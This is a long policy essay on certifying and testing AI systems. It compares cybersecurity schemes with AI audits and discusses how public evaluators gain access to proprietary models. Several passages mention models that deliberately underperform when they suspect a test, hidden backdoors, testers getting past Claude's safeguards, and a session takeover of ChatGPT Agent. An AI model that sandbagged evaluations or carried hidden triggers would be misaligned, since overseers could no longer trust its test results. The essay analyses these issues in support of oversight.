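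The Pentagon could have kept some outside checks without assessing everyone. If it randomly selected 20% of the 76,598 companies for assessment over three years, 100 assessment firms would each have to do about 51 assessments a year, which is close to what they might manage. If a contractor could save $200,000 by faking its self-assessment and had a 20% chance of being exposed by an outside check, a penalty above $1 million would make cheating unprofitable. If the Pentagon checked only 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million, which many small firms could not pay, though they could still lose their contracts, which may worry them more. California could use the same method to make its planned vendor attestations more trustworthy.

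### What Cyber Essentials has achieved

Cyber Essentials avoided CMMC's shortage by requiring much less. It covers five areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs it and an outside assessor marks the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's devices. The basic version therefore falls between a vendor attestation and an audit, because the assessor can spot an answer that doesn't meet the requirements but usually can't tell whether an answer is true. There are several hundred certification bodies, and a small company can afford the fee.

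The best-known evidence that Cyber Essentials works is the British government's report that organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. If the certificate itself caused that reduction, it would be very good value at £320.

But certified organisations probably differed from others before they applied. In the government's 2024 survey of cyber breaches, only 3% of businesses said they adhered to the scheme. Many of them probably have competent IT staff and managers who take security seriously, and would have had fewer breaches anyway. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 12.5% chance, and the certificate changes neither. If all the careful firms and none of the careless ones were certified, certified firms would still make 92% fewer claims.

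The real division cannot be that neat, so the certificate probably has some effect. Two other pieces of evidence support this. In 2015 Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University tested 200 known vulnerabilities against networks typical of small companies, and found that the five sets of controls stopped or reduced nearly all of them. That result does not depend on which companies choose to certify, though a real company may apply the controls less carefully than a researcher. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, required its roughly 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and reported that security incidents then fell by about 80%. Careless partners had to take part too, which removes much of the self-selection problem. But there was no comparison group, so other security improvements at the time may explain part of the fall.

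The government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* (2024) relied largely on surveys and interviews. About four in five users said that the controls helped to protect them. People who have paid for a certificate may be inclined to think well of it, and most cannot know how many attacks it stopped. A better evaluation would be possible when the government next extends the requirement. It could apply the requirement a year early to a random half of the affected contracts, then compare breaches among suppliers in the two groups. The same design would work for AI certificates, provided that failures were common enough to compare.

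### A yearly certificate for a model that changes every few months

An AI company may replace its main model several times a year. If it does so every three months and an assessor tests its current model once a year, customers will spend about nine months of each year using models the assessor never saw. FedRAMP had a similar problem long before chatbots became common, because cloud companies update their software constantly.

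Until recently it dealt with the problem by slowing companies down. A provider had to ask permission before making a significant change to its service. Many built separate versions for the government, which often lacked the newest features. In February 2026 FedRAMP let providers notify agencies of changes instead, as FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out how much notice each change requires:

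| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary software patches | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service, without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | An AI feature that uses federal data in a new way, such as for training | 30 and 10 business days before the change, and again afterwards |

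The rule on new models makes sense for data security, because federal data should be about as safe as before if the new model runs on the same servers behind the same controls. But the new model may be more likely than the old one to invent facts or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. An agency could use it for two weeks before receiving any notice.

GSA's AI clause requires contractors to give notice of harmful changes within seven days, but a contractor that has not tested a new model for them may not know of any to report. GSA could instead ask for a few days' advance notice of every new model and use its right to run automated tests before agencies switch to it. That would delay improvements far less than the old permission system did.

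FedRAMP's larger reform, called 20x, replaces long written descriptions of security with measurements that providers can collect automatically. Companies can also apply without an agency sponsor. Under the older route, an assessor tests selected controls every year and must cover all of them only once every three years (FedRAMP). Under 20x, the yearly assessment for Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, covers every key indicator. Providers must also report quarterly on changes, weaknesses they have decided to accept and security incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* warns that providers that neglect these continuing duties will lose their certification.

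The new system, 20x, opened to all providers in the summer of 2026 (FedRAMP's *Propelling Change*, 2026), but only 37 of the 557 certified services had used it by late November, and most of those passed during the pilot. The search company Perplexity obtained the first full Class C certificate, and nearly 100 other products had begun the process (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). It is too early to know whether services that pass under 20x suffer fewer breaches than those that used the older route.

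For AI, the most useful part of 20x is the idea of measuring controls continuously. A developer could report every day how many dangerous requests its filters blocked, how many missed requests its staff later found, and which version of the model was in use. An assessor would visit once a year to check that the developer was measuring honestly.

### The fast track for AI services

FedRAMP also gave some AI products priority. In August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) began to fast-track chatbots for everyday use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to:

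- offer business features such as single sign-on and control over each user's access
- keep customers' data separate, and keep anything a model learned from that data in the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
- be available through GSA's main contract schedule
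- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. By November 2026, ChatGPT had a pilot certificate at Class C, Google's Gemini for Government had one at Class B, and Anthropic had begun the process, according to Will.

The fast track shows that a government can shorten the wait for a popular product without dropping the security check. It also gave OpenAI an advantage, because only an established company has customers in five large agencies. A small company with a safer product would have struggled to qualify. A government that certifies AI safety could reserve some places in the queue for companies with no federal customers.

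None of the criteria concerns how the AI behaves. FedRAMP certification shows that a provider protects the data its customers enter, but the provider can do that while its chatbot gives dangerous advice. Officials may overlook the difference, since they have misread the certificate before. According to FedRAMP, far too many people believed that its authorisation meant the whole federal government had accepted the risk of using a service, when each agency still has to decide for itself. FedRAMP adopted the term "certification" to reduce that confusion. The marketplace could also state on each AI service's page whether anyone has assessed the model's behaviour, and link to any results.

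### Why safe behaviour is harder to certify

Most items on a security checklist have a definite answer. For example, an assessor can list every administrator's account and check whether each one requires a second login step. If they all do, the company has met the requirement, and software can repeat the check every hour.

Nobody can list every request that a chatbot might receive. Suppose an assessor sends a model 3,000 random prompts and gets no dangerous answers. The assessor can then be 95% confident that the model gives dangerous answers to fewer than one in 1,000 similar prompts. If the model answers a million such prompts a day, almost 1,000 of the answers could still be dangerous. An attacker won't choose prompts at random, and will keep trying until one works. Security assessors face attackers too, which is why FedRAMP requires attempted break-ins as well as checklists at its higher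 levels. But security assessors have decades of experience with how computer networks fail, and the five controls in Cyber Essentials are effective because so many attacks use the same few weaknesses. AI testers do not yet know whether a similarly short list would prevent most harm from AI.

Many of the controls around a model are much easier to check than the model itself. An assessor can find out who is able to copy its weights, whether the company keeps logs of what its agents do, whether an alarm reaches someone at night, and whether a manager approved a release before the required tests were finished. A FedRAMP-style assessment would suit these questions, and many of the firms that already carry out FedRAMP assessments could do this work after some training. For the model's behaviour, a buyer should ask for a dated test report that names the version tested, and treat it as out of date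 when the model changes.

### Checking the model once

The number of suppliers matters for AI purchasing as it does for CMMC, because many more companies sell products containing AI than build advanced models. Suppose 5,000 suppliers sell a government products that run on 20 underlying models. An audit at Brundage and colleagues' lowest level costs at least $300,000, so auditing every supplier would cost at least $1.5 billion and require far more specialists than exist. Auditing the developers of the 20 models would cost $6–12 million. The suppliers could then complete a questionnaire closer to that of Cyber Essentials, covering what they had added to the model and which data they let it use, with random outside checks on their answers.

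For this to work, a buyer has to know which model is inside each product. FedRAMP has recently made that easier. Since November, its marketplace has listed the outside services a certified product depends on and shown which of them are also certified (FedRAMP, 2026). An agency could use a similar list of models to find every product affected when a tester discovers a serious fault in one of them.

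Small suppliers would still need help, and a government should arrange it before setting a deadline. It could pay for the first assessment of companies below a certain size, or set a lower standard for products that can do little harm. The Pentagon waited until four months before its deadline to grant its main concession to small contractors, a suspension. By then some had already paid for certificates and others had done nothing. The suspension rewarded the companies that waited, and they will have less reason to prepare early for the next deadline.

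## Access to proprietary models for public research bodies

Evaluators need access to the models they check, and for the strongest models this usually requires the developer's permission. Most universities, national laboratories and government institutes can use only the public product, with its filters on. A few public bodies get deeper access, either by agreement or, in Europe, by law.

### What each level of access reveals

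*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three broad kinds. With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, and white-box access adds a full view. The first three rows of this table are black-box, the fourth is grey-box and the last is white-box.

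| Access | What the researcher can do | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send prompts to the public product | Does the product give dangerous advice to people who ask for it? |
| Unfiltered version | Query a model that has no filters or refusal training | Could the model help an attacker who got past the safeguards? |
| Reasoning traces | Read the model's working as well as its answer | Did the model fail a test because it lacked the ability, or because it held back? |
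| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Could a customer undo the safeguards with a little extra training? |
| Internals and weights | Inspect and alter the numbers that make up the model | Is there a hidden behaviour that no test prompt has triggered? |

Unfiltered versions of models are useful because a refusal hides what a model can do. If a chatbot refuses to answer 100 questions about growing a pathogen, the researcher learns that the safeguards work on those questions, but not whether the model could have answered them.

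Reasoning traces can help researchers detect when a model answers badly on purpose. If a trace includes a remark that the model is probably being tested, researchers have a reason to distrust the score. But traces do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so a trace with no sign of deliberate failure is weak evidence that the model did its best.

Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries. A researcher who can only send prompts needs about 300,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the researcher can multiply the chances of the successive words and get the answer's probability almost immediately, but only for wording that the researcher thought to check.

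According to Charnock and colleagues, prompts alone have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Researchers with white-box access can look for signs of a backdoor inside the model, although the methods are still young. They do not need their own copy of the weights, because the developer can run their tools on its servers and return the results. But if they have a copy, the developer cannot withdraw it, replace it or watch the tests.

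Researchers can already do all of this with models whose weights are free to download, and much academic work uses them. The methods also work on proprietary models, but the findings may not apply to them. For example, a university's finding that a downloadable model has no backdoor does not show whether Claude has one.

Deep access is of little use without enough time for testing. Evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

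### What the British and American institutes receive

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on voluntary arrangements with developers. These arrangements can still provide extensive access. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the institute unfiltered models, unreleased safeguards and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed some of its safeguards as a result.

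The UK AI Safety Institute has not always named the models it tests when publishing results. In May 2024 it released results for five models but identified them only by colour, so no customer could act on the findings. That November, it and its American counterpart jointly reported that testers had got past the built-in safeguards of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. Anthropic had supplied the model voluntarily, so public bodies that rely on voluntary access can still publish unfavourable findings.

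CAISI, as the American counterpart is now called, also gets access through agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, experts from other agencies can take part, and tests can take place in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement gives no terms for publishing results.

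In 2025 CAISI found in testing that an attacker could combine two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one working day of CAISI's report.

Government access to proprietary models in the United States has become less voluntary than it looks, because a developer that needs officials' goodwill before a launch will find it hard to refuse them a model. In June, President Trump ordered officials to create a framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. In August, ARI (2026)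 wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

Outsiders know very little about the terms. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, the thresholds for including a model, or the list of "trusted partners" who get early access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it had still not published them as of 10 September. A university therefore cannot find out how to become a trusted partner.

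CAISI has also become less independent. News reports now call it CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An institute with excellent access that publishes nothing may still help developers fix faults, but it cannot help a hospital choose between two models or reveal that an auditor passed a model too easily.

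### Company credits and a model at Los Alamos

University researchers often need money to run the models. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme led by the US National Science Foundation, offers them computing power, data and AI models, many donated by companies. When it began in January 2024, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers access to Claude.

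The credits mostly buy ordinary queries (the first row of the table), and the sums are small for serious testing. METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access in six days at OpenAI, so $1 million would pay for two and a half inquiries of that size. Researchers who depend on donated credits also have some reason to soften their criticism of the donor, which can decline to renew the gift. If the government bought the credits and let independent scientists decide who received them, the developer would have no say in which projects went ahead.

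National laboratories have received access closer to that in the last row. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. They planned to use it for work that included disease research, power grid protection and nuclear security. The agreement was for using the model rather than auditing it, and permission to run a model does not include permission to examine its internals. Still, a developer that trusts a government laboratory to host its model will find it harder to argue that no public facility is secure enough for testing.

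Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory version in 2025. Their bill would require developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to submit models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the national laboratories, so it already has secure sites and nuclear scientists.

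### Europe's rights of access

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has given the European Commission the right to evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission can do so if a developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying with the law, or to investigate systemic risks from one of the most capable models. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. In principle, these powers cover every row of the table.

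The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, 200 times the largest fine under the Illinois audit law. The Commission can also require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the Commission appointed sixty independent experts in June to a scientific panel that supports this work. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a formal alert, which may lead to an evaluation. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations, so a professor on the panel might examine a model that their university has no right to access.

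The main gap is that the act's duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, and research before that point is largely exempt. A company could use a dangerous model internally for months before the Commission had a clear right to test it. Officials must also protect trade secrets, and the act does not require them to publish each evaluation.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives university researchers their own right of access to data, but not to models. Since October 2025 they have been able to apply for unpublished data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A national regulator decides who qualifies, usually within 80 working days. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. A platform can object that sharing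 the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose another way to provide what the researcher needs.

The EU Digital Services Act's rules on researchers' access to non-public platform data are a good model for AI because the company does not choose the researcher and the researcher has to publish. But enforcement of the Act has been slow enough that an AI model could be released, replaced and retired before the company was fined. X had to comply from August 2023 with a separate provision giving researchers access to public data. The Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing that access.

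ChatGPT's new status under the DSA will also let researchers apply for some of its data. They might ask how often its search function gave voters the wrong polling date. They could not use this right to obtain the model's weights or an unfiltered version of it.

### Government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act draft would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before it released them. If a model seemed unacceptably dangerous, the Commerce Secretary could block its release. The sponsors' outline, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), includes civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger protections.

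Anthropic has voluntarily committed to giving embedded evaluators "employee-like access" and is already working with them, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Six companies signed the accord on 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, but its commitments are voluntary, so a company that gives evaluators access can also withdraw it.

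Evaluators embedded in a company can notice things that a visitor would miss, such as a manager dropping an awkward test a week before launch. They could also start work while a model was still in training. That would ease a problem that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified in a proposal for compulsory CAISI testing. Under the proposal, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would have had force only as long as CAISI had enough staff to keep up.

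*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, and cites as precedents the Pentagon staff who oversee work in weapons factories and federal oversight of banks and nuclear plants. The record at banks is mixed. In 2012 about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none was based in the offices of the unit that lost more than $6 billion that year on bad trades. Evaluators at an AI company would need the right to choose which teams and models to examine, or they could spend years examining the wrong ones.

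Evaluators posted at a company could also grow too friendly with the people they see every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant for this reason. AI changes faster than reactors do, but an evaluator might need a year to understand a company's systems, so two or three years in each post would be a sensible compromise. Barring evaluators from working for the host company for a year after they leave would also help.

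### What public testing adds to certification

The main argument for access is that a public institute, whose income does not depend on the developer's approval, can be a useful check on auditors whose income does. In the California section's example, the chance of losing its registration had to exceed 24% to deter an auditor from selling an easy pass. If a public institute retests a third of certified models and detects 80% of the undeserved passes among them, the chance of exposure is about 27%, which is just enough if officials always act on its findings.

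Public testing also trains evaluators. ARI argues that the government should provide independent assurance at first, because no private market exists yet, and hand over some of the work as approved private firms become available. If an institute with 100 evaluators lost 15 a year to audit firms, its director would see a staffing problem, but a profession with perhaps a few hundred specialists would gain valuable recruits who had already tested frontier models.

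Access to the model itself matters both for auditing it and for training evaluators. Illinois gives its auditors a right to documents, but auditors cannot learn from documents what an unfiltered model can do. An evaluator who has only sent prompts to a public chatbot will not have learned how to search a model's internals.

### Theft, trade secrets and staff time

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting access. A thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards and run the model without supervision, and nobody could undo the theft. If each site with a copy had an independent 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft across ten sites would be almost 10%.

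The risk of theft is a strong reason not to send copies of a model's weights to ten universities, but a much weaker reason to refuse their researchers access. Charnock and colleagues recommend interfaces that let researchers run advanced tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. More sensitive work could take place on the developer's premises or in isolated environments for analysing confidential information, which Brundage and colleagues call clean rooms. If the tests run on its premises, the developer could record them and train its next model to pass them. Using a government facility like Los Alamos avoids that problem but creates a second copy to guard. For the few models that could do the most harm, one well-guarded extra copy seems worth the risk.

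Trade secrets are harder to contain because people remember what they learn. Researchers can infer details of a model's design from log-probabilities alone, and an evaluator who visits several developers may unintentionally pass on a useful idea. A confidentiality agreement can prohibit such disclosures but can't reverse them. Institutes can reduce the risk by giving each evaluator only the information needed for the task and assigning different people to rival companies. The agreement should cover details of how the model was built, such as its architecture and training data, but not a finding that the model helps people make weapons, even if the developer would prefer to keep that confidential.

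Evaluations also take up busy engineers' time. If three engineers each spend 20 working days supporting an evaluation, at $2,000 a day each, it costs the developer $120,000. A large company can easily afford that, but ten national institutes making separate visits would occupy the same engineers for 200 working days, most of a year. Governments should therefore share tests and results where secrecy allows, and let smaller countries send staff to join a larger institute's evaluation.

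### Researchers who come without an invitation

Many useful findings come from academics who test public products without asking permission. Developers' terms of service often prohibit bypassing safeguards, so these researchers risk losing their accounts or, less probably, being sued. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against people doing good-faith safety research or suspend their accounts.

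Signatories to the EU's code of practice agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who do not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. They also agree to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. But the code is voluntary, and each developer sets its own criteria for admitting evaluators.

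Legal protection costs taxpayers nothing and mostly benefits researchers whom no institute would have chosen, but it cannot give them access to anything the developer withholds. Criminals may also claim to be researchers when caught. A rule that protects only people who report a flaw promptly and keep instructions for working attacks private would deal with most such cases.

### Who decides what the public learns

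An institute that relies on invitations may soften its findings to be invited back. Outsiders can rarely prove this because they do not see the first draft. METR has acknowledged similar pressure in its inquiry at OpenAI, even though it took no fee. The joint report on Claude is evidence against the worst version of this fear, but it is only one report.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose an institute evaluates 40 models and finds serious problems in ten. If developers block half of the unfavourable reports, readers will see 35 reports, five of them unfavourable. They will conclude that about 14% of the models have serious problems, when the true figure is 25%.

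A fixed rule would prevent most of this. The institute could publish the name of every model it tests, how long it had to test it, what access it received and its main conclusions, by a date set before testing begins. The developer could correct factual errors and ask for a delay while it repaired a flaw, but could not veto the conclusions. Under the EU's code, a developer can normally delay an evaluator's findings for no more than 30 working days. Some developers might respond by withdrawing from voluntary testing, which is a good argument for making access a legal right first.

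A legal right of access would not protect an institute from its own government. Even with every power in the SAFE AI Act draft, CAISI's evaluators might publish nothing if the White House did not want the results released. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST. The move alone would not have made CAISI independent, because it would have stayed within the executive branch. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results by the same deadline regardless of which company or official they embarrassed. If a finding were too dangerous to publish, the centre could disclose that it had withheld something and give the full report to a congressional committee with security clearance.
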